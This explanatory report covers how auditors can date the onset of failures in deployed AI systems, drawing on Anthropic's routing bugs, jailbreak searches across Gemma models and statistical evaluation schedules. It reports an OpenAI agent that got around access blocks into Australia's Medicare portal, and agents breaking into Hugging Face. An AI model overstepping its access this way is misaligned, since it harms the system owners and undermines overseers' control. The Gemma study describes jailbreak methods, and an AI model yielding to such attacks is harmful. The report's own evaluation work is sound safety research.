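On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and the replies got worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

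The onset date depends on the threshold for failure. If failure means that more than 0.5% of requests go to the wrong servers, it began on 5 August. If the threshold is 1%, it began between 29 and 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers the same model, the share never rose above 0.18%, so that deployment didn't fail by either definition.

A one-off test could easily have missed the fault in its first weeks. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a test of 100 unrelated requests would have had a 55% chance of including at least one of them. But Anthropic describes the routing as "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If an auditor sent all 100 requests in one conversation, the chance of reaching a wrong server would be close to 1%. Even a misrouted request might have produced a reply that looked acceptable. Anthropic says its own evaluations missed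 the problem partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

Some users noticed sooner and complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only when complaints became more frequent late in the month. By then the two other faults had begun. One made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, among other errors, and Anthropic reversed the change responsible on 2 September. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

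An auditor who failed Sonnet 4 on 31 August only because its replies were poor would therefore not have known which fault the test had detected. Fixing the stray characters would have changed the result of a test for that fault, but perhaps not the result of a general quality test.

The remaining fault shows that a weakness can exist before it causes a failure. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes discarded the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, so the failure began with the August change.

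The onset date is slightly uncertain even with internal logs. Anthropic's account dates the change that exposed the bug to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could never reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so it doesn't know whether the bug affected that model at all.

### An act in June, found in August

An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 while researching public medical spending. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, it got around blocks and accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed individuals' Medicare details.

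Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's account, reports that the company discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. At the time, OpenAI was reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The timing of the discovery therefore depended more on the July incident than on anything that happened in June.

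OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the hack. The agency read the email the next day and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. Australia's own systems had not flagged the hack, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will investigate why.

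None of these dates is the onset. The act shows that the agent could and would get around access controls by 18 June, but it may have been able to do so weeks earlier. If the agent had failed an evaluation on 1 June, the latest possible onset would be 17 days earlier. On 1 August, a fail would have added nothing to the evidence from the June logs, and a pass would have been hard to interpret because the test might have missed the behaviour or OpenAI might have changed the agent since June.

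It is also unclear whether this agent counts as a deployed system. Asianet Newsable couldn't establish whether the intrusion happened during testing, and OpenAI's account suggests it may have. An agent still in training or evaluation has no launch date from which to measure T.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

OpenAI took three days to recognise the sycophancy problem. Anthropic reversed the stray-character change after eight days but took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing fault. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for about eight weeks, and the underlying behaviour possibly for longer.

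The average of these delays is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay, because companies can publish accounts only of failures they have found, and they can most easily date failures caused by a single change. If an agent gradually becomes less safe as its memory fills up, there may be no particular release that caused the problem and no obvious date to report, so such failures could be common and still be absent from this record.

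### Comparing versions of a model

Evaluators can also date a failure to a change of version by testing successive versions in the same way. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) does this for four generations of Google's Gemma models. It uses an evolutionary search that starts from 400 harmful requests and repeatedly modifies them, for example by adding a role-play or encoding the text. The search keeps the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. An attack succeeded if a small language model judged the reply to be harmful and not a refusal.

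Mitra ran the search three times on each model:

| Generation | Parameters | Attacks that succeeded | Standard deviation over three runs | Original requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 3.7 points | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 10.6 points | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 1.3 points | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.2 points | 4.6% |

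Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack, even with the original requests and no search. All three of its runs had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

Three runs per model are still too few to reach conventional statistical significance. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those splits every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. A fourth run per model would have lowered that minimum to 0.03. Mitra calls the pattern directional and does not claim significance.

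The variation between runs also matters for an auditor who needs a yes-or-no result. Suppose a model fails if more than 30% of attacks succeed. Gemma 3 would fail in every run, and Gemma 1 and Gemma 4 would pass in every run. Gemma 2's average is well below the limit, but its three runs ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, so it would fail in one of them. An auditor with only that run would date the failure one generation too early.

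Reusing old attacks would have caused a larger error. When Mitra replayed attacks from the other generations on Gemma 3, 4.5% to 6.7% succeeded. The Gemma 2 attacks had succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2. An auditor who kept using them would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, but a fresh search found the opposite.

The types of harm also changed. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4, while misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 4. An auditor would therefore get a different history for each behaviour. Some of these figures depend on the judge. A larger model reviewed 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful and also labelled 34 of them harmful, but only five of ten in the copyright category.

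If these results hold, a service that upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 became more vulnerable on the day of the upgrade, and less vulnerable when it moved to Gemma 4. Each operator decides when to switch, so the release date of Gemma 3 does not give the onset date for such a service. The comparison can't identify the cause of the change. The models differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, but Mitra had no access to training details and could not rule out other explanations.

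### Changes that providers don't announce

Operators who run a downloaded model know when it changed, but those who rent one through an API often don't. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried 25 programming prompts on several Claude models through the public website, running each prompt three to five times. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Sonnet 4.5's output was stable across both days.

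Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. If so, two evaluations a day apart would have dated the onset to within a day, far more precisely than a single evaluation could. But chance is also a plausible explanation, because their repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed. If a prompt had a constant 20% chance of failing each independent run, four passes one day followed by at least one failure in four runs the next would happen 24% of the time. With 25 prompts, one such change is weak evidence that the infrastructure changed.

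A larger change took place in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (cited by Chishti and colleagues) found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The drop is too large to be chance, but the two measurements only date it to within three months. The code itself may not have got worse, because a sentence of explanation above the code is enough to stop it from running. Chishti and colleagues saw some models add such text when the prompt asked for code only.

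That sentence is still a failure for a program that passes the reply straight to a computer. Whether an update starts a failure can therefore depend as much on the deployment as on the model. Chishti and colleagues recommend that operators define their own requirements and test them separately, since an update can improve the average score while breaking one application.

The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues can date such changes much more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a change made the model leak data or help with malware. Nobody seems to have combined such monitoring with evaluations for harmful behaviour on a large scale.

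### Why incident collections give no failure rate

Collections of incident reports cover many more failures than the detailed accounts do. *Evaluation Blindness* covers 36 incidents, 19 of which triggered no alert. The median time to detection was 72 hours, and it ranged from two hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation process itself.

These delays are rough. The four infrastructure incidents have a median of two hours, but Anthropic's faults, which were also in its infrastructure, took between a week and a month to resolve. The overall median of three days also conflicts with the definition of a "silent" failure, which is one that people discover weeks to months later. If 19 of the 36 incidents met that definition, the median could not be three days, so either people discovered some of the silent failures sooner or the recorded delays are wrong.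 A second person checked the author's classification of 20 incidents, but not the delays.

The collection also mixes failures of language models with failures of other systems, such as the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999, and a Waymo self-driving car. Many of the cases come from court documents and regulators' filings, so serious failures are heavily overrepresented.

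Failures that take a long time to discover are underrepresented in any such collection. Suppose failures begin at a steady rate throughout a year, and people discover half of them after three days and the other half after 300 days. At the end of the year, a researcher who collects every discovered failure will have 99% of those that take three days to discover but only 18% of those that take 300. The slower group will make up 15% of the collection instead of half, and the median delay will be three days. Failures that nobody discovers will be missing however long the researcher waits.

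A failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of deployments and how long each has been running. Pan and colleagues show how much this matters with the Californian records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode, which include the miles driven:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
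| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had almost four times as many events as Zoox, but its rate per mile was a seventh of Zoox's. Someone who saw only the event counts would have ranked the two companies in the wrong order. Collections of AI incidents have only event counts, so Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes and decline to calculate rates from them.

The estimators for current status data can't make up for the missing exposure, because they require passes as well as fails. Given 36 fails and no passes, they would estimate F at 100% throughout, as they do when every evaluation follows a complaint. A meaningful estimate would require the launch date, evaluation date and result for each of a set of comparable deployments, including those nobody had complained about.

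## Choosing evaluations that narrow down the onset time

An auditor who plans the evaluations in advance can choose when to test and can record the launch date, evaluation date and result for every deployment. With almost no extra effort, the auditor can also pick at random, at launch, the age at which each deployment will be evaluated, and keep to it whether or not anybody complains about the deployment. Evaluation timing is then independent of the onset time by design rather than by assumption, provided the vendor keeps a working copy of any deployment it withdraws early.

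### The best age for a single evaluation

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ and each deployment gets one accurate evaluation at age c. Nearly every deployment will pass if c is very small and fail if c is very large. We learn little about λ in either case, so the best age is somewhere in between.

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about λ by its Fisher information. With n independent observations, the variance of a good estimate is about 1 divided by n times this information. An exact onset time has information 1/λ². A single status has

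(dF/dλ)² / [F(1 − F)].

The numerator is large when a small change in λ would greatly change the share that has failed, and the denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no result. With F = 1 − exp(−λc), the derivative is c × exp(−λc), and the whole expression simplifies to c²/(exp(λc) − 1). Dividing by 1/λ² and writing x for λc gives the share of the information that a single status keeps:

x²/(eˣ − 1).

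If onset times are exponentially distributed with rate λ, a single pass/fail evaluation at age t gives the most information about λ when x = λt satisfies 2(eˣ − 1) = xeˣ, which gives x ≈ 1.59. The best age is therefore 1.59/λ, when about 80% of deployments have begun to fail. An evaluation at that age gives about 65% as much information about λ as observing the exact onset time.

| Share failed at the evaluation | Age, if the hazard is 5% a month | Information kept |
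|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 10% |
| 50% | 14 months | 48% |
| 80% | 32 months | 65% |
| 90% | 46 months | 59% |
| 99% | 92 months | 21% |

The result is older than the literature on current status data. In *Sampling errors in the determination of bacterial or virus density* (1939), Haldane considered how far to dilute a sample when a test shows only whether it contains any virus particles. Citing Fisher, he wrote that the best dilution leaves an average of 1.6 particles per test, which makes 80% of tests positive. He also noted that accuracy changes little near the optimum. An auditor who tests when half the deployments have failed needs only about 35% more deployments to get the same precision as one who tests when 80% have failed.

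The best age for testing depends on λ, which the auditor is trying to estimate. Malevich and Müller (2018), in *Optimal designs for inspection times of interval-censored data*, suggest choosing a plausible range for λ and then the schedule that does best in the worst case within that range. For a range of 2% to 10% a month, that means testing at about 31 months, which keeps 45% of the information at either end of the range.

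Few AI deployments will run unchanged for 31 months, and waiting for 80% of them to fail would expose users to a great deal of harm. Engineers face a similar choice when testing destroys the product. The 2022 paper *One-Shot Device Testing Data Analysis under Logistic-Exponential Lifetimes* assigns a cost to imprecision and to failures, then chooses the inspection times that minimise the total. If failures would do serious harm, the auditor should test earlier and accept a less precise estimate. At a failure rate of 5% a month, testing at 12 months keeps 44% of the information and testing at six months keeps 26%.

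### Spreading the ages and the dates

If the hazard is constant, testing everything at month 12 is better than spreading the tests over the first year. The auditor's original schedule, which tests 40 chatbots at each of months 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, keeps an average of 25% of the information. Its 200 evaluations provide about as much information as 113 evaluations at month 12.

The other 87 are needed to check whether the hazard is constant, which tests at a single age can't do. If the auditor tests half the chatbots at month 6 and half at month 12, a steady 5% hazard should result in 26% of the younger group and 45% of the older group failing. If there was a burst of failures just before month 12 instead, almost none of the younger group should fail.

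Testing at ages that are far apart gives a more precise estimate of the Weibull shape parameter. With 100 chatbots at month 6 and 100 at month 12, the margin of error is about 0.7, too wide to distinguish a moderately rising hazard from a falling one. Moving the younger group to month 1 reduces the margin to about 0.4, even though only about five of those chatbots will have failed. For life tests with periodic inspections, *Planning Life Tests in which Units are Inspected for Failure* (1986) warns that equally spaced inspections can be inefficient, especially when the hazard falls with age, and suggests equal spacing in log time. For three ages in the first year, that would mean roughly months 1, 3.5 and 12 instead of 4, 8 and 12.

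If all the tests take place in the same week, the auditor still has to assume stationarity, even with a spread of ages, because older deployments also launched earlier. The auditor can relax that assumption by testing 16 or 17 chatbots a month for a year, with a mixture of ages each time. This takes no more evaluations than testing all 200 at once, and an update that affects every chatbot in March will show up at different ages in different months.

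### When every deployment passes

Suppose 40 deployments all pass an evaluation at six months. The maximum likelihood estimate of the hazard is zero, which nobody should believe, but the passes do set an upper limit. Under a constant hazard λ, the chance that all 40 independent deployments are still sound is

exp(−40 × 6 × λ).

If the hazard of failure is a constant λ a month, the probability that 40 independent deployments all pass at six months is exp(−240λ). This equals 5% when λ = (log 20)/240, or about 1.25% a month. Any higher hazard would produce 40 passes less than 5% of the time, so 1.25% is a 95% upper bound. When every deployment passes, the bound is about 3 divided by the total age of the deployments at evaluation. To show that the hazard is below 0.5% a month, an auditor testing at six months would need about 100 deployments, all of which would have to pass.

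A test with a sensitivity of 0.70 raises the bound to 0.018. Each deployment then passes with probability 1 − 0.7F(6), so 40 passes rule out only values of F(6) above 10.3%, compared with 7.2% for a perfect test. If the test is perfect but one of the 40 deployments fails, the bound becomes 0.020.

Whether the deployments fail independently matters much more. If all 40 always fail together, the bound is (log 20)/6, or about 0.5 a month, which is 40 times as high as if they failed independently.

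The formula treats 20 deployments tested at 12 months as equivalent to 40 tested at six months, because both groups have a total age of 240 months. The two groups are equivalent only if the hazard is constant. Without that assumption, 40 passes at six months are no evidence about the hazard in the seventh month.

### Checking at regular intervals

Testing the same deployment repeatedly narrows the onset time to the interval between its last pass and its first fail, provided failures last until the next check. The auditor no longer needs a population of similar chatbots to find that interval.

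Over a short period, repeated checks estimate a constant hazard only slightly better than a single check. Malevich and Müller calculate that five equally spaced checks can keep 93% of the information in exact onset times, compared with 65% for one. But at a hazard of 5% a month, the fifth check would come more than six years after launch. Checks at months 3, 6, 9 and 12 keep 45.0%, while a single check at month 12 keeps 43.8%. Even continuous monitoring for a year would keep only 45.1%, because more than half of the deployments would not have failed yet. The extra checks are mainly useful for dating each failure to within three months, showing whether the hazard changes, and letting the vendor repair failures sooner.

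Engineers who maintain equipment with hidden faults, such as an alarm that nobody hears until there is a fire, have long planned their checks around that last benefit. Suppose each check is perfect and the vendor immediately repairs any failure that it finds. At time u after a check, a deployment is still sound with probability exp(−λu). Averaging this over an interval of length τ gives the share of time that the deployment spends in undetected failure:

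1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ).

With λ = 0.05 a month and τ = 3 months, this is 7%.

| Time between checks | Share of time in undetected failure |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 7% |
| 6 months | 14% |
| 12 months | 25% |

For short intervals the share is about λτ/2, because a failure begins on average halfway between two checks. Halving the interval therefore roughly halves the exposure and doubles the number of evaluations. If an evaluation costs a and each month of undetected failure costs b, the total cost per month is about a/τ + bλτ/2. It is lowest when

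τ = √(2a/(bλ)).

At a 5% hazard, quarterly checks are best if an evaluation costs about as much as a week of undetected failure. If the evaluation costs four times as much, the best interval is twice as long.

An imperfect test lets failures go undetected for longer. If its sensitivity is 0.70 and its misses are independent between checks, quarterly checks leave a deployment failing undetected 12% of the time. If the test always misses a particular kind of failure, repeating it doesn't help detect that kind.

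The US Navy has data of this kind. Potter (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Improve Weapon System Predictive Maintenance?*, describes weapons that the Navy tests when they leave the fleet for maintenance and again before they return. The model assumes at most one failure between a weapon's return to the fleet and its next test, followed by immediate repair. An interval from age a to age b that ends in a pass contributes

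exp(−∫ₐᵇ h(u) du)

to the likelihood, and one that ends in a failure contributes 1 minus that.

In this model, a repair makes the weapon work again but doesn't make it new, so its hazard still depends on its total age. That may suit a chatbot whose vendor patches one fault and leaves everything else in place. If the vendor reinstalls the whole system, it would make more sense to measure age from the reinstallation. The model assumes only that a failure lasts until the next check, which is a weaker assumption than that it is permanent. But a failure as brief as ChatGPT's five days of flattery in April 2025 would have only about a 5% chance of coinciding with a quarterly check.

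Testing a weapon again before it returns to service also confirms that the repair worked. If an AI model isn't retested after a patch, an auditor who finds the same failure three months later can't tell whether it came back or never went away. Record-keeping matters too. Potter could not calculate standard survival curves for the two weapon systems because some measurements were missing and the identifiers for individual weapons were unreliable. Similarly, an auditor who can't match a chatbot's June result to its March result can't use them to narrow down when a failure began.

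### Searching through archived versions

If the vendor archives every version of a deployment, the auditor can narrow down the onset after the fact. Suppose there are 365 daily versions and the latest fails. The auditor first tests version 183. If it fails, the failure began in versions 1 to 183, and if it passes, the failure began in versions 184 to 365. The auditor keeps testing the middle of the remaining range until one version is left. Each test halves the candidates, and since 2⁹ = 512 is more than 365, nine tests are always enough. Programmers call this bisection and use it to find the change that introduced a bug.

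The search dates the failure of one particular deployment, so it requires no assumptions about stationarity, independent timing or similar systems, but it depends on three other conditions.

**The archive must contain the whole system.** If the vendor kept the model but not the prompts, tools, filters, memory and documents, the auditor can't reproduce a failure that came from a changed permission. An archived agent may also behave differently than it did in March if it queries today's database. Customers of a hosted model may have no archive at all. Chishti and colleagues propose logging the model's name and the time of every test run, but they note that providers rarely expose version identifiers. The log records the result of each test, but an auditor can't use it to rerun the old model.

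Even with a complete archive, testing old versions can date only failures caused by changes inside the system. If a newly published jailbreak exploits a weakness present from launch, every archived version will fail against it, and the search will place the onset at the release of version 1 instead of the date the jailbreak was published.

**The search is reliable only if the failure is permanent.** Suppose the deployment failed from day 150 to day 200, worked again, and has been failing since day 300. Version 183 fails, so the search moves to earlier versions and ends at day 150. The vendor might then undo an update whose fault it had already fixed, while the present failure continues. If the first failure had instead lasted from day 100 to day 149, version 183 would have passed, and the search would have found day 300 but missed the earlier failure. Testing one version from each month first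 would catch any failure longer than a month, but would take about 12 more evaluations.

**Every test result must be correct.** A single wrong result can send the search into the wrong half of the versions, and it never goes back to check the other half. Suppose the failure began on day 50 but version 183 passes by mistake. Every later version fails, so the search ends at version 184, more than four months too late. If the search ends right next to a version that passed early on, that version is worth retesting.

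If every onset day is equally likely, the search finds the right day only about a quarter of the time with a sensitivity of 0.70 and no false alarms. Running each test three times and counting the version as failing if any run fails raises the sensitivity to 0.97 and the success rate to about 89%, provided the misses are independent. This takes up to 27 evaluations, still far fewer than 365. But with a specificity of 0.98, three runs would also wrongly fail 6% of sound versions, so the auditor should repeat the tests on the versions just before and after the apparent onset to confirm the result.

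Random variation in a model's replies makes such mistakes likely, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs are enough. If a failure occurs in a small share of replies, the auditor needs enough runs of each version to distinguish the failure rate before the change from the rate after it.

### Monitoring a few deployments continuously

Continuous monitoring gives onset dates but may be too expensive for every deployment. An auditor could monitor a few and evaluate many others once.

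Suppose the auditor monitors 40 chatbots for a year. Twelve begin to fail by month 6 and another eight by month 12, so the estimate of F(6) is 30%, with a margin of 14 percentage points. The auditor also evaluates 1,000 other chatbots once each, all at month 12, and half of them fail. This puts F(12) very close to 50%, though these evaluations alone can't be used to tell when during the year the failures began. In the monitored group, 12 of the 20 failures began in the first six months, so the combined estimate of F(6) is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. The estimate is unchanged, but the margin shrinks to 11 points, about what 68 monitored chatbots would give on their own.

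Li and Li develop a general method for evaluations at many ages. They prove that adding right-censored data to current status data makes the error shrink with the square root of n instead of the cube root. Adding one-off results to a monitored group can also reduce the error.

Li and Li's method uses both kinds of data to estimate a single onset distribution. It gives the right answer in large samples if the analyst correctly models either the onset times or the timing of the observations. Averaging the two separate estimates, as in an ordinary meta-analysis, is unsuitable because the estimate from one-off results doesn't follow a normal distribution, and the usual weights give it almost no influence as both samples grow.

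The method doesn't require a constant hazard or any other formula for the curve, but it assumes that the monitored and unmonitored deployments have the same onset distribution. Li and Li consider this reasonable when both groups come from the same population at about the same time, and they extend the method to groups that differ only in recorded characteristics. If a vendor monitors only its most important customers' chatbots and also maintains them more carefully, the combined estimate will be wrong. Choosing the monitored group at random avoids this problem at the start, although a vendor may still fix a failure sooner if it can see it. The auditor can partly check the assumption by comparing the two groups at the same age. If 50% of the one-off evaluations at month 12 find a failure but only 20% of the monitored chatbots have failed by then, the groups shouldn't be combined.

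One-off evaluations also have to take place at ages when some deployments have failed and others haven't. Li and Li require this for every combination of recorded characteristics, so an auditor may have to leave out results from the first days after launch.

### When developers have to evaluate again

Developers' current rules combine fixed intervals with triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for regular Risk Reports with external review. When version 3.0 was released in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* described a commitment to publish a report every three to six months.

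The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security measures for developers of advanced models. Its chairs describe it as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must complete the full risk-management process before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the code also calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life, and for monitoring after release. Another law firm, BCLP, describes an assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there are doubts about the developer's safety framework or whether the developer is following it.

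Suppose each of these rounds included a perfect test for the failure and an immediate repair. A deployment with a 5% monthly hazard would then spend 7% of its time in undetected failure if the rounds were three months apart, 14% if they were six months apart, and 25% if they were 12 months apart. But a report on a company's models is not an evaluation of each deployment. For example, an operator who gives a chatbot access to a new database may create a failure that the model's developer never tests for. The rules also target severe risks whose hazard nobody has measured.

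Triggers work best for failures that arrive with an update. If a system passes just before an update and fails just after it, evaluators know the onset almost exactly. Testing the update before release can also keep the failure from reaching users. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. They would do the same for each lasting change a self-modifying system makes to itself. For an agent that saves new memories every day, that could mean testing every day.

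Chishti and colleagues propose that operators set a separate limit for each kind of risk. In their example of a coding assistant, an update must pass more than 95% of the tests on complex database code, follow the required format every time and cause no security violations. The operator reviews any update that misses a limit before adopting it. This works only if the operator knows about the update and can delay it, so operators still need tests at fixed intervals to catch silent changes by a provider, new jailbreaks and changes in what users ask.

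Testing updates before release and checking the deployed model periodically complement each other. Suppose a deployment has a 5% monthly hazard of failure, three fifths of which comes from updates, and testing before release stops all of those failures. The remaining hazard is 2% a month, so with yearly checks the deployment would be in undetected failure 11% of the time instead of 25%.

What triggers an evaluation also affects how analysts can use its result. Extra evaluations prompted by doubts about a system's safety are as selective as those prompted by complaints. If developers recorded the reason for each evaluation along with its date and result, analysts could estimate the onset distribution from the scheduled evaluations and use the others to date individual failures.
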